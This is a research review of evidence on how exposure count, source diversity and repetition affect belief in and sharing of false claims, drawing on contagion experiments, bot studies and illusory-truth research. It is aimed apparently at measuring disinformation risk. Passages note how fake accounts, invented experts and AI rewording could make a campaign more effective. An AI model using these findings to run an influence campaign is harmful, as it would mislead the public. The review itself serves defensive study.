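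This is the best evidence so far for concentrating exposures. Here *f*(2) is 6.0 and 2 × *f*(1) is 2.0, so giving one person two adopting friends produces three times as many adopters as giving two people one adopting friend each. The second friend was about five times as effective as the first, far above the near-doubling that Wan and colleagues' model requires. The result is also unusual. Lee and colleagues compared it with earlier studies and found only one, on link sharing, in which a second adopting contact multiplied the likelihood of adoption. That study did not randomise the number of contacts.

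Friends in common made a large difference. Lee and colleagues call this embeddedness and measure it as the share of two people's combined friends whom they both know, which averaged about 2%. Encouraging one friend who had no friends in common with a person had no detectable effect on that person. Encouraging two such friends added about 0.23 points. At twice the average embeddedness, the figures were roughly 0.15 points for one encouraged friend and 0.43 for two. (These effects are much smaller than those in the table because most encouraged friends never redeemed a coupon.)

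The researchers found that indirect paths through shared friends were too weak to explain how the coupon spread. They think the explanation is that people with friends in common have stronger relationships. A newly created AI persona has no friends in common with its targets, so the coupon experiment may overstate how much influence the persona could have, at least until it has become part of a community.

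Even strong reinforcement from a second friend produces few adopters if people rarely have two friends who adopt. Suppose each targeted customer has a 10% chance of adopting. Someone with two such friends then has an 18% chance that exactly one adopts and a 1% chance that both do. Using the seven-day estimates, the possibility that one friend adopts adds 0.18 percentage points to that person's chance of redeeming a coupon, and the possibility that both do adds only 0.06. Lee and colleagues therefore doubt that marketers would gain much by targeting pairs of friends instead of random individuals. This limit doesn't apply to someone who runs fake accounts, because they can make all of them post.

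It is less clear how much of this applies to disinformation. The outcome was redeeming a coupon for a real product, and unlike a belief, the product may be more useful to people whose friends have it too. Friends told each other about the coupon in their own way, without automatic notifications, and nobody counted how often they mentioned it. The experiment supports counting sources, but it can't show what happens when the same source repeats a message.

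Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2020) found similar evidence in a field experiment in 200 villages in Malawi. They used network data to choose which farmers should first learn about a new agricultural technology, then followed adoption for three years. Their results fit a model in which many farmers need to learn from several people before they adopt. However, unlike a farmer who risks part of a harvest on a new technique, someone who believes a rumour often risks nothing.

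### Hashtags and Twitter bots

Sharing a post is closer to the spread of disinformation than redeeming a coupon is, but the evidence on sharing is weaker. The best-known data come from *Differences in the Mechanics of Information Diffusion Across Topics*, by Romero, Meeder and Kleinberg (2011). They collected more than three billion tweets from August 2009 to January 2010 and studied the 500 hashtags used by the most people. They counted someone as a user's contact if the user had addressed that person in at least three tweets.

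For each hashtag, they took everyone who had not yet used it but had *k* contacts who had, and calculated the proportion who used it before another contact did. This is the right quantity for detecting reinforcement. Averaged over all 500 hashtags, the proportion peaked at about 2%, when two to four contacts had used the hashtag, and then declined.

The curves varied by topic. Romero and colleagues measured each curve's persistence, or how much it stayed near its peak after reaching it. They divided the area under the curve by the area of a rectangle as long as the curve and as high as its peak, so a curve that stays near its peak scores close to one. Political and sports hashtags were more persistent than average. Music hashtags and "idioms" such as #cantlivewithout were less persistent, so people who didn't pick up an idiom early seldom did later.

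Romero and colleagues saw the political result as the first large-scale support for complex contagion. A political hashtag can alienate some of a person's contacts, so people may want to see others use it first. High persistence shows that later contacts still had an effect, but people may not have needed them. If every contact had the same independent chance of causing adoption, the curve would be flat and its persistence would be close to one, the highest possible score. The curve's early rise to a peak is better evidence of reinforcement, and it appears in the average for all topics.

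The number of contacts is also an incomplete measure of exposure, because some people repeat a hashtag more than others. The median political hashtag had about 10 mentions per user, compared with 6.6 for all hashtags and 3.5 for idioms, so each additional contact probably brought more exposures when the topic was political. Repetition doesn't fully explain persistence, though, since music hashtags had as many mentions per user as political ones but low persistence.

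The researchers didn't classify hashtags as true or false, and using a hashtag doesn't show what someone believes. They studied only hashtags that had become popular, and warned that their curves predict adoption but don't necessarily show influence.

In *Evidence of complex contagion of information in social media*, Mønsted, Sapieżyński and colleagues (2017) tried to get closer to cause and effect by creating the exposures themselves. Their students built 39 Twitter bots that posed as people in the San Francisco Bay Area and gathered about 25,000 followers. In late 2014, the bots promoted eight hashtags that had never appeared on Twitter. Most were benign, such as #getyourflushot and #highfiveastranger, but #BanksySF spread an invented rumour that the street artist Banksy was in San Francisco. The researchers measured whether followers retweeted the content.

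The team compared two models. In the simple one, a user sees each tweet with chance *q* and then retweets with chance *ρ*, so after *N* tweets the probability of a retweet is 1 − (1 − *ρq*)<sup>*N*</sup>, regardless of which bots sent them. In the complex model, the probability depends only on how many different bots sent the tweets, and it follows an S-shaped curve with a soft threshold. The complex model fitted better for every value of *q* they tried, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

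This suggests that different sources matter, but it doesn't clearly show a threshold. The two models differ both in what they count and in the shape of the curve. Mønsted and colleagues didn't fit a model in which each new source has the same independent chance of causing a retweet, so the complex model may have fit the data better only because it counted bots instead of tweets.

The simple model predicted too few retweets after a small number of exposures and too many after a large number. Extra exposures therefore added less than they would have if each had the same chance of prompting a retweet. If people needed a threshold number of exposures before retweeting, the model would have erred in the opposite direction. If anything, this favours counting apparent sources over counting re-exposures.

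The team also didn't randomise how many bots each person followed. The bots looked for people who tended to follow back, and those who followed several may have been more active or less discerning than those who followed only one. For this reason, Lee and colleagues don't class the study as a randomised experiment. The model comparison also combines all eight hashtags, so it can't show whether the Banksy rumour spread differently from the encouragement to get a flu shot.

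Other data suggest that repeated exposure does little to spread ordinary news. *Impact of Repeated Exposures on Information Spreading in Social Networks* cites a study of Digg, a site where users voted for news stories. Cascades there stayed small because the network was clustered and repeated exposures had limited effect. Exposures through redundant ties seem to have been wasted, much as Granovetter expected for rumours.

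### Why exposure curves mislead

Most evidence on sharing is observational. Researchers record how many of a person's contacts have shared something and whether the person then shares it too. Plotting the share rate against the number of contacts who shared can suggest a threshold where none exists.

When similar people cluster, simple contagion can look complex. Tang, Kaiser and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent contagion complexity*, simulated 256 people in two communities with few links between them. Each contact who had adopted had an independent 1% chance of converting a person in one community and a 4% chance in the other. A single curve fitted to the whole population was S-shaped, which many people would take as a sign of complex contagion, even though all the individual responses were simple.

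The curve bends because people with few adopting contacts mostly belong to the cautious community, while those with many mostly belong to the credulous one. Suppose 90% of people with one adopting contact are cautious, and 90% of people with ten are credulous. The average chance of adoption is then 1.3% with one contact and 31% with ten. If each contact independently gave everyone a 1.3% chance of adopting, ten contacts would give only a 12% chance. An analyst who didn't know about the two communities would mistake this difference for strong reinforcement.

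In the simulations, this illusion appeared only when the communities were well separated and differed enough in how easily their members adopted. When Tang and colleagues scattered the people who adopted easily across both communities, the curve looked like simple contagion again. Political rumours probably meet both conditions fairly often, since people inclined to believe the same rumour tend to follow one another.

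A platform's feed can also create a false threshold. If a feed shows a post to 10% of users when one friend has liked it and to 60% when two have, and everyone who sees the post has a 5% chance of sharing it, the sharing rate rises from 0.5% to 3% with the second like. Yet that like doesn't make anyone who sees the post more likely to share it. An analyst who knows which friends liked the post but not who saw it would wrongly conclude that people need confirmation from a second friend before they share.

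Limited attention can distort the curve in the other direction. People with twenty contacts who have shared a post often have many contacts in total, so they miss more of what their contacts share. Their recorded exposures then overstate what they saw, which makes later exposures look weaker than they are. This may partly explain why the Twitter curves declined after their peak. Very active users have the opposite effect. They see more posts and share more of everything, so they are concentrated at the high end of a curve and can make repetition look more powerful than it is.

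These problems can even reverse a result. Kozitsin and Proskurnikov (2026), in *Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media*, examined more than 19,000 likes on 308 local news posts among about 290,000 users of VKontakte, a Russian social network. After accounting for likes among friends of friends and for the number of separate groups formed by the friends who had liked a post, they found that each extra friend who had liked it was associated with a lower chance that the user would like it too. They suggest that limited attention and the platform's choice of posts may explain this, but they couldn't see which posts VKontakte had shown to users.

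#### Patterns in the whole network

Some researchers look for complex contagion in how something spreads across a whole population. In *Evidence for complex contagion models of social contagion from observational data*, Sprague and House (2017) found that a complex model captured the fast rise and slow decline of online fads better than a simple one. It also predicted when the Ice Bucket Challenge, a viral charity stunt, would peak and how long it would last. But a good forecast doesn't establish why individuals took part. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, growth with moderate reinforcement looked almost the same as growth without reinforcement. Early on, few people have two contacts who have adopted, so reinforcement rarely has an effect.

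The reverse error is also possible. Pond, Magsarjav and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Contagion Features without Social Reinforcement*, studied a model in which people only write and quote. Half the time, a person copies a short passage, about three words on average, from a randomly chosen contact. Otherwise the person writes new words drawn from a common vocabulary. Nobody in the model waits for a second source or pays more attention to a passage that several contacts have used.

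Pond and colleagues measured information flow by how well one person's past words predicted a contact's later ones. Flow along each link fell as networks became denser, and links between communities carried less information than links within them. Both patterns are typical of complex contagion, but the first probably arose here because a person with many contacts quotes each of them less often.

In complex contagion, spread is greatest when communities are neither too separate nor too mixed, but Pond and colleagues found no such optimum in their model. They also measured how predictable people's words are rather than how many people adopt something. Still, the model shows that weak long ties are not enough to prove reinforcement. Centola's experiment is less open to this objection because people in both kinds of network had the same number of buddies.

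#### Telling the two kinds apart

Tang and colleagues also propose a way to distinguish real reinforcement from a mixture of people who respond differently. They fit one, two or more response curves to part of the population and check how well each version predicts the responses of the people left out. If a single S-shaped curve predicts as well as several, reinforcement is the better explanation. If two simple curves predict better, the population probably contains two kinds of people. The method picked the right explanation in simulations with two communities, but the researchers haven't yet found such a mixture in real-world data.

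*Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks* (2023) presents a classifier that needs only one observed spread and tells the two kinds of contagion apart by their different patterns of correlation. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (2024) allows simple, complex and spontaneous adoption within a single process, instead of assuming that everyone adopts in the same way. That seems more realistic for a false claim, which some people will accept at once and others only after friends have repeated it. But neither method can recover exposures that nobody recorded, and outside researchers rarely know what a feed has shown each user.

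### Has anyone tested false claims?

Nobody appears to have run the experiment that would settle this question, including between 2024 and 2026. It would randomly vary how many of a person's contacts passed on a false claim, then measure whether the person believed or shared it. Psychologists do measure belief in repeated false statements, but usually without a social network. One obstacle may be ethical, since a realistic experiment would require researchers to spread falsehoods among people who hadn't agreed to it.

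*Beyond the "Truth"* covers false election rumours on Truth Social, but it counts exposures without separating their sources. The number of users in its data drops sharply after 29 exposures because Donald Trump had made exactly 29 rumour posts. Many users had evidently reached 29 exposures through his account alone, so the study's rising curve can't show that people wait for several sources.

Researchers who need a threshold for belief in misinformation have to assume one. *Modeling the amplification of epidemic spread by individuals exposed to misinformation* (2024) combines Twitter data with a simulated epidemic in which people become misinformed once enough of their contacts have shared misinformation. The modellers tried a range of thresholds, including a single exposure, and lower thresholds left more people misinformed. Their results show what would follow from each threshold, but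 the choice between thresholds is not based on measurement.

The experiments on harmless behaviour also don't justify a threshold in a risk metric. Reinforcement clearly raised the chance that people would adopt some of these behaviours, but the increase was gradual, and some people adopted after a single contact. Centola found a smaller gain from the third email than from the second, while Lee and colleagues tested no more than two friends. These results give some reason to put extra weight on a second source when people are copying their friends, but no reason to treat a fifth or tenth exposure as the point at which someone starts to believe a false claim.

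## How does belief change each time a claim is repeated?

Psychologists have measured how much truer a claim seems after each repeat, which the network experiments did not. They find that the first exposure adds the most and later ones add less and less. This is the opposite of a threshold, and it counts against the idea that repetition matters more than reach. But most of the research uses trivia, and repetition has a much smaller effect on how true news headlines seem.

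### The standard experiment

Psychologists have known about the illusory truth effect since a 1977 experiment. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* reports that people in the experiment rated trivia over several sessions and gave repeated statements higher truth ratings than new ones, whether or not the statements were true.

In a typical experiment, people first read a list of statements while doing an unrelated task. Minutes or weeks later, they rate the truth of some of those statements mixed with new ones. Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021), in *The Trajectory of Truth*, had 567 British adults sort 64 trivia statements by topic, such as geography or sport. The participants later rated these statements and an equal number of new ones from 1 (definitely false) to 7 (definitely true).

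The researchers chose statements that people in a trial run couldn't confidently call true or false, such as "The area between the eyebrows is called the Glabella". Each statement was new to some participants and repeated for others, so differences between the statements couldn't explain the result. Repeated statements scored 4.5 on average, and new ones scored 4.1.

Participants first see a "new" statement when they rate it. The difference in ratings between new statements and those shown once before therefore corresponds to the difference in belief between people a campaign hasn't reached and people it has reached once. This difference is *f*(1), the first step of the response curve.

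### Why repetition makes a claim seem true

The most widely accepted explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which people take something in. A sentence is easier to read the second time, and people treat that ease as a sign of truth. This habit is reasonable when most of what people hear is true. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) cites research in which people rated statements truer when they appeared in an easy-to-read font, even without repetition. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which the effect reversed after people had learned to associate ease with falsehood.

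A second explanation, the referential theory, is that reading a statement links its ideas in memory and reading it again strengthens those links, which makes the statement seem more coherent and therefore truer. Some ideas, such as "student" and "teacher", are already closely linked, while others, such as "sailor" and "secretary", are not. The two explanations are compatible, because stronger links would also make a statement easier to process.

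Neither explanation requires a second source. Nine posts from one account should have much the same effect as one post from each of nine accounts, unless readers also draw conclusions from the number of sources. The repeats can also use different words, but in the referential theory they have to mean the same thing. A campaign whose fake accounts told conflicting versions of a story would therefore gain less from repetition.

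### The response curve

Measuring how belief changes with each repetition requires more than a single repeat, and Hassan and Barber tested many. They showed people trivia such as "The gestation period of a giraffe is 425 days" for four seconds at a time and asked how interesting each statement was. In their first experiment, statements appeared between one and nine times in random order during a session of about an hour. In the second, they appeared up to 27 times. A week later, participants rated the truth of these statements and new ones from 1 to 6.

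| Earlier showings | Average truth rating, experiment 1 (51 people) | Average truth rating, experiment 2 (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (new) | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | not tested |
| 5 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 7 | 4.49 | not tested |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | not tested | 4.72 |
| 27 | not tested | 4.87 |

In experiment 1, the first showing added 0.51 points, the next two added 0.12 each, and the six after that added about 0.03 each. In experiment 2, the 18 showings after the ninth added 0.09 points in total, which could easily be chance. In both experiments, a logarithmic curve, which rises more and more slowly, fitted the ratings better than a straight line.

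The biggest rise in ratings came at the first showing, which accounted for about half of the total rise. If belief had a threshold at, say, the fifth showing, ratings would have stayed near 3.76 at first and then jumped. Individual people may still have thresholds that the averages hide. But if everyone's rating jumped by the same amount, about half of the people who jumped would have needed only one showing.

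On these figures, showing a claim once to each of nine people would raise belief ratings about five times as much in total as showing it nine times to one person. Nine showings raised the average rating by 0.93 points, while one showing to each of nine people would raise nine ratings by 0.51 points each, or 4.59 points in total.

The samples were small, partly because many people dropped out. Most differences between neighbouring rows of the table are too small to be reliable, so the flat stretch between three and seven showings may be noise. All the trivia was true, because Hassan and Barber didn't want to leave participants with false beliefs. They cite earlier work in which repetition raised belief in unfamiliar true and false statements equally.

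Other research broadly supports this pattern of diminishing returns. Hassan and Barber describe a study by DiFonzo and colleagues in which people read rumours up to nine times within a story, and each repeat increased belief less than the one before. That study used only one rumour for each number of repeats, so its ratings are less reliable.

### Repeats in daily life

People online usually come across a false claim again after hours or days. To study repetition under more realistic conditions, Fazio, Pillai and Patel, in *The effects of repetition on belief in naturalistic settings*, texted 435 Americans five trivia statements a day for 15 days. Half the statements were false, such as "Lima is the capital of Chile". On day 16, participants rated the truth of ten statements from 1 to 6. Counting this final survey, they had seen each statement 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 times.

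Each doubling of the number of views raised ratings by about 0.25 points, equally for true and false statements. The second view therefore added as much as the third and fourth combined, or the ninth through sixteenth combined. Ratings were about one point higher after sixteen views than after one, which is roughly the average gap between the true and false statements.

Belief was still rising at 16 views, but in Hassan and Barber's second experiment it had flattened after nine. In either case, reaching more people raises total belief more than repeating the claim to one person. Fifteen texts to one person added about one point by the final survey, while one text to each of 15 people would add about 3.75 points in total.

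Fazio and colleagues found no difference in belief between statements sent every day and statements sent every few days. But the daily texts came just before the final survey, so recency may have offset a weaker effect from close spacing. *Impact of Repeated Exposure to Polarized Health-Related News* cites research that found a stronger effect when repeats were spaced out. So it is still unclear whether five exposures in a week have the same effect as five in a month.

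To find out why the curve bends, the team simulated two versions of a simple memory system. One stored every exposure to a statement equally well, while the other stored an exposure less well if the statement was already familiar. Only the second version reproduced the curve. This may be because people pay less attention to things they have seen before, although other mechanisms could produce the same shape.

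If inattention is the cause, rewording a claim might keep later exposures from losing their effect. Generative AI makes rewording easy, so this would seriously limit how well these curves apply to AI-generated disinformation. Neither Fazio and colleagues nor Hassan and Barber tested this effect of rewording, because they repeated every statement word for word.

### How large is the effect?

Ye and colleagues combined 182 studies published between 1977 and 2025, with 31,184 participants in total. They measured the effect of repetition as *g*, the average rating of repeated statements minus the average rating of new ones, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely ratings vary.

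Small studies tended to report larger effects, probably in part because researchers had not published small studies that found no effect. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated *g* at 0.37. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement scores higher than 64% of new ones, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

In Hassan and Barber's experiments, a single showing raised ratings by 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, about twice that estimate. Their curve is therefore probably a better guide to how the effect changes with repetition than to how large it is.

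For news headlines, *g* was only 0.17, which places the average repeated headline above 57% of new ones. Ye and colleagues suggest that headline studies often used less ambiguous material, and that people may read social media posts more cautiously than trivia.

#### Fake headlines

Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018), in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, tested false headlines that the fact-checking site Snopes had investigated. They showed people the headlines as Facebook posts and asked whether they would share them. Minutes later, 949 participants rated these and other headlines for accuracy on a four-point scale. Fake headlines scored 1.77 if people had already seen them and 1.65 if they hadn't. The number of participants who, on average, rated the fake headlines as accurate nearly doubled, from 38 for unseen headlines to 73 for repeated ones, but this was still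 less than 8% of participants.

In another experiment, the researchers tested people again a week later. Fake headlines scored 1.60 if they were new, 1.66 if people had seen them once and 1.70 if they had seen them twice. Pennycook and colleagues describe this as a steady increase and conclude that the effect of repetition compounds. The second exposure added slightly less than the first, but the three scores are too close together to show whether each exposure adds more or less than the one before.

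The two exposures also involved different tasks. People who had seen a headline once had rated its accuracy when they saw it, while those who had seen it twice had first said only whether it was familiar. Rating accuracy tends to weaken the effect of repetition, so the experiment may understate the effect of a single ordinary exposure.

#### What people do when they first see a claim

Ye and colleagues found that repetition had little effect on belief when participants judged the truth of statements in the exposure phase (*g* = 0.10, not reliably different from zero). The effect was larger when participants did unrelated tasks in that phase (*g* = 0.42) or simply read or listened to the statements (*g* = 0.47). *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure* reports the same pattern for headlines. Repetition raised belief in headlines that people had first rated for interest,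 but not in those they had first rated for truthfulness.

People scrolling through a feed probably don't judge the truth of every post, so the larger figures seem more relevant to social media. Even when people do judge a claim, the protection appears to wear off after about two days.

Distraction may weaken the effect of repetition on belief. Ly, Bernstein and Newman (2024), in *An ongoing secondary task can reduce the illusory truth effect*, gave some participants a second task, such as counting the vowels in a word. Across three experiments, repetition tended to affect these participants less than those who only read the statements. Repeated posts that people half-notice in a feed may therefore have less effect than statements that paid participants read carefully.

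#### Corrections and rewording

Clear signs that a claim is false can reverse the effect of repetition. When researchers gave such a sign during the exposure phase, for example by attributing the claim to an unreliable source, people rated repeated claims as less true than new ones (*g* = −0.18). An exposure that comes with a convincing correction may therefore reduce belief, so risk metrics shouldn't count it the same as an exposure without one.

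Ye and colleagues found that labels alone made no reliable difference, but they had only five results for labels. Pennycook and colleagues tested a label that Facebook had used, "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". It made people less willing to share fake headlines, but repetition still made the labelled headlines seem more accurate.

Ye and colleagues detected no difference between the effects of word-for-word repeats (*g* = 0.36) and reworded ones (*g* = 0.63). The second figure comes from only 16 of the 366 results, so it is weak evidence that paraphrases have a larger effect. It does suggest that paraphrases have some effect, which supports counting exposures to a claim in all its versions instead of views of a single post.

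### Claims that people already reject

Repetition can also make people more inclined to believe claims that contradict their views. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* (Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which seeing such claims once before raised their ratings by about 0.5 and 0.6 points on a six-point scale. The researchers tested people after only 15 minutes, so the results don't show a lasting change of mind. Pennycook and colleagues likewise found that repetition raised belief in fake headlines that went against participants' politics.

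Repetition increases belief in extremely implausible claims much less. Pennycook and colleagues found no effect for statements such as "The earth is a perfect square", which scored 1.11 when new and 1.13 after one earlier showing, on a six-point scale. Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022), in *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, looked for a weaker effect by showing statements five times and using a scale from −50 to +50. Repetition raised the average rating from −43.6 to −41.2, so people still thought the statements were plainly false. Only about half of the 232 participants gave the repeated statements higher ratings, and 28% gave them lower ones.

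Lacassagne and colleagues discuss a possible explanation from a 2019 paper by Fazio and others. Repetition may raise an underlying degree of belief by the same amount for every claim, while people call a claim true only when that belief passes a cut-off. For an absurd claim, almost everyone would start so far below the cut-off that a small increase would make no visible difference.

A cut-off like this could reintroduce a form of threshold, even though the underlying curve has none. Suppose belief follows a bell curve across the population. Suppose also that one showing raises it by 0.37 standard deviations and seven showings raise it by three times as much, which matches the logarithmic curve in the text-message experiment. The table shows roughly how many extra people would then accept a claim after 7,000 exposures.

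| People who accept the claim at first sight | Extra believers if 7,000 people see it once | Extra believers if 1,000 people see it seven times |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 830 | 406 |
| 4% | 306 | 221 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 23 |

About 4% of participants in Pennycook and colleagues' larger experiment accepted the new fake headlines. At that rate, showing a claim to new people still gains more believers than repeating it to the same people. Repetition gains more only for the claim that almost nobody accepts at first sight, and even then it gains very few. If one showing raises belief by only 0.17 standard deviations, the estimate for headlines, reach gains more believers in all three cases.

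The exception therefore depends on the size of the effect, which nobody knows for such claims. Such an exception would fit Centola and Macy's suggestion that bizarre stories need more confirmation than familiar ones.

### When repetition looks like persuasion

People often see that someone who keeps repeating a political claim wants to convince them, whereas trivia has no obvious purpose. In a 2013 experiment, Koch and Zerback gave people a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. According to Hassan and Barber, the interview stated one, three, five or seven times that microcredits had reduced poverty.

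Repetition directly increased the statement's credibility, but it also led readers to see the interview as an attempt to persuade them. This caused reactance, the resistance people feel when they think someone is pushing them, which made readers trust the speaker less and find the statement less believable.

In *Wiederholung und Wahrheit*, Koch and Zerback report a separate experiment with German election slogans, in which repetition raised credibility only among people who already knew something about the topic. They also saw signs that credibility rose at first and later fell.

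Advertisers have long used the term wear-out for a similar pattern, in which further repeats of an advertisement stop helping or begin to do harm. Koch (2017), in *Again and again (and again)*, reviewed research on repeated persuasive messages and found that attitudes most often improve up to a point and then worsen. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis by Schmidt and Eisend in which attitudes peaked at about ten exposures.

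An older theory by Daniel Berlyne attributes the early rise to growing familiarity and the later fall to boredom. Koch objects that this leaves out the moment when people recognise that someone is trying to persuade them. The peak may also depend on the time between exposures and on how noticeable the message is, so ten is not a general limit.

These advertising studies measured attitudes, such as liking a product, and people can tire of an advertisement without doubting what it says. Hassan and Barber found no decline in truth ratings up to 27 showings. A setting full of advertising also does not necessarily make people wary. In *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, repetition raised belief under both low and high exposure to advertising, except when people were concentrating on accuracy.

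A disinformation campaign can backfire if readers notice the same account pushing the same story. The campaign can try to avoid this by spreading its exposures over many apparent sources, apart from any credibility those sources add. If readers don't notice the repetition, belief may keep rising where open repetition would have backfired. But there is no evidence in this research that later exposures would raise belief more than the first.

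### How long the effect lasts

Henderson and colleagues tested people immediately after the exposure phase, and again after a day, a week and a month. Repeated statements still seemed truer after a month, but the effect shrank over time. Because they tested the same people at every interval, their result is better evidence of fading than comparisons between unrelated studies. Ye and colleagues' figures are less clear, with a *g* of 0.46 with no delay, 0.36 for delays of up to a week and 0.25 for longer ones.

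Because the effect fades, a campaign that reaches someone in March may gain by reaching them again before a November election, even if a second exposure in March would have added little. But Henderson and colleagues showed each statement only once before testing belief in it, so they couldn't determine whether belief lasts longer after several exposures or how often a campaign would have to renew it.

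This possibility also doesn't make repeating a claim generally better than reaching new people. If the effect of the March exposure has mostly faded by November, showing the claim to a new person just before the election may work about as well as showing it again to someone who saw it in March.

### Does a higher truth rating change what people do?

Someone whose rating of a claim rises from 3.8 to 4.3 on a truth scale may have come to believe it, or may just find it familiar and feel a little less sure that it is false. *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect* counted 19 different measures of truth in this literature, none of them validated, so it is unclear how much conviction a half-point rise represents.

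*The illusory truth effect leads to the spread of misinformation* reports that people were more willing to share claims they had seen before, apparently because they thought those claims were more accurate. If so, a campaign that repeats a claim to the same readers could also reach new people when those readers share it.

Repetition may also encourage sharing without changing belief. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* describes an experiment by Effron and Raj in which people saw false headlines up to four times. Participants considered it less unethical to share headlines they had seen before, even when they didn't believe them. A curve based on truth ratings would not show this effect.

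The evidence that repetition changes behaviour is weaker. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* compared people who saw invented COVID-19 vaccine headlines once with people who saw them several times. Repetition raised the perceived accuracy of anti-vaccine headlines from 2.18 to 2.56, about a third of a standard deviation, but did not change whether people intended to get vaccinated.

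This doesn't show that repeated falsehoods are harmless. In Lee and Albarracín's review, beliefs predict behaviour so weakly that a belief shift of a third of a standard deviation would change behaviour by only about 0.06 to 0.1 standard deviations, even if the link were entirely causal. The vaccine experiment had roughly 500 participants, probably too few to detect a change that small. Such an effect could still matter across millions of people, but psychologists have yet to show that repetition alone produces it.

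## Do several sources persuade more than one source repeated?

Threshold models count different sources, while most truth-rating experiments count repeated exposures. Each new source also adds an exposure, so the two counts usually rise together. Only experiments that vary them separately can show which one a metric should use.

The number of accounts can also differ from the number of sources behind them. Suppose a false story about a vaccine quotes an invented doctor. One account could post it four times, four accounts could quote the same doctor, or four accounts could each quote a different doctor. Readers get four exposures in every case. Researchers have compared different pairs of these cases, which is one reason their results seem to conflict.

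### One person who sounds like a crowd

*Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007) studied how people judge what a group thinks. In one experiment, 177 students read comments from a focus group of New Jersey homeowners about preserving open space, an issue the researchers had made up. Some students read one comment, some read three by the same homeowner, and others read those three under three different names. The students then estimated how many of the state's homeowners supported the idea.

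The average estimate was 57% after one comment, 66% after three comments from one person and 72% after comments from three people. Repetition by one person therefore raised the estimate about 60% as much as comments from three people did.

Weaver and colleagues give a higher figure, an average of 90% across their studies. They appear to have divided one group's final estimate by the other's, here 66 by 72. That method gives even a single comment 79% of the influence of three people, so the 90% figure overstates the effect of repetition. When the researchers combined their experiments, three people had significantly more influence than one person repeating the opinion.

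In another experiment, students read an email from a member of a fictional Belgian party, either once or with two extra copies of the text underneath that looked like a software quirk. The copies raised students' estimates of support for the email's view from 38% to 44%. The result held among students who knew they had read one person's message three times. Weaver and colleagues explain that a repeated opinion comes to mind easily, and people take this ease as a sign that many others share the opinion.

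Knowing a group's views gives people some protection against a repeated minority opinion, but only briefly. Princeton students knew that most of their peers opposed adding professional schools to the university. When participants estimated campus opinion immediately, one student's repeated calls for such schools had no effect. Among participants who first spent five minutes on an unrelated article, average estimates were 3.6 on a seven-point scale after one call, 4.4 after three calls from one student and 4.7 after calls from three students. People seldom judge a claim as soon as they see it on social media, so the delayed estimates are probably closer to what happens there.

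All these experiments measured how popular an opinion seemed, and people can think an opinion is popular without agreeing with it. Weaver and colleagues describe a 1981 experiment by Harkins and Petty in which a student who made three arguments for comprehensive exams was no more persuasive than one who made a single argument. A repetitive account may therefore make a view look common without persuading anyone. Looking common could still make the view more widely shared if, as Centola and Macy argued, people want to know that others accept something before they risk disapproval.

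### Several reports that rest on one source

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people discount agreement between reports that all rely on the same source. They gave 240 Americans invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles that predicted growth, each citing a different expert, and one that predicted the opposite. Another group read similar articles, but the four that predicted growth all cited the same expert. A comparison group read one article on each side.

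On a 100-point scale, readers who saw four experts were 15 points more confident of growth than the comparison group, and readers who saw one expert cited four times were 13 points more confident. The two-point difference could easily be due to chance. Most readers had noticed the sources, since they could pick out the experts' names afterwards, and the result was the same among those who identified every name correctly.

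A second experiment used student essays about a Swedish tax policy. Every favourable essay contained the same six facts, so extra essays added no new arguments. Essays with different sources raised confidence by 12 points and essays with a shared source by 11.

These results don't show that several outlets are more persuasive than one outlet repeating itself. Readers in both larger conditions saw four favourable articles while the comparison group saw one, so repetition alone could explain the whole increase. The results do suggest that when several reports agree, readers may care little whether those reports rely on one expert or four.

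In another experiment, half the participants said beforehand that articles from different sources would be more believable than articles from the same source. Even these participants were not reliably more confident when the sources differed. But there was a six-point gap, and with about 40 people per group, the experiment may have been too small to confirm a real difference.

Readers did discount a shared source when the claim was about something anyone present could have seen. In articles about a bear at a high school, several student witnesses raised confidence by 23 points, but one witness cited in every article raised it by only four. For an economic forecast, readers may assume that journalists chose the same expert for a good reason. If so, a campaign might need only one invented expert to support a false forecast but several invented witnesses to support a false report of an event.

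#### More than four posts

Four reports may be too few to reveal a difference between one source and several. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed 132 participants up to ten mock social media posts in favour of genetically modified crops, each from a different news outlet. For one group, all the posts quoted the same expert, and for the other, each post quoted a different one. Participants rated how far they agreed after one, four, seven and ten favourable posts.

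Agreement rose in both groups between the first post and the fourth. It then levelled off among people who saw the same expert each time, but kept rising among those who saw new experts. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, produced the same pattern.

This is a problem for any metric that simply counts accounts or outlets. Everyone in the experiment saw ten favourable outlets, but the last six had no detectable effect on people who kept seeing the same expert. However, the researchers excluded participants who clearly misremembered the experts, so the result applies to readers who noticed the names, and someone scrolling quickly might not notice them.

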